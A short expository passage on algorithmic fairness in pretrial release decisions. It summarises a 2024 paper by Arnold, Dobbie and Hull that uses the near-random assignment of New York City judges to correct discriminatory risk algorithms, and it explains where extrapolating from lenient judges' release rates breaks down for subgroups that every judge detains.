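Arnold, Dobbie and Hull apply such estimates in a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024). They define an algorithm as discriminatory if its inputs differ systematically between groups of people who would behave the same way. They use the near-random assignment of New York City's judges to remove those differences, and find that the corrected algorithms also predict more accurately.

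Extrapolation works best when the most lenient judges release nearly everyone, because the estimate then depends little on the shape of the curve. It works for the average defendant in a group if some judges release most of the group. But every judge may detain all the defendants in a small subgroup, such as those with one particular item on their record, which leaves no curve to extend for them. An analyst who assigns them the group's estimated risk assumes that they resemble the defendants whom judges released.
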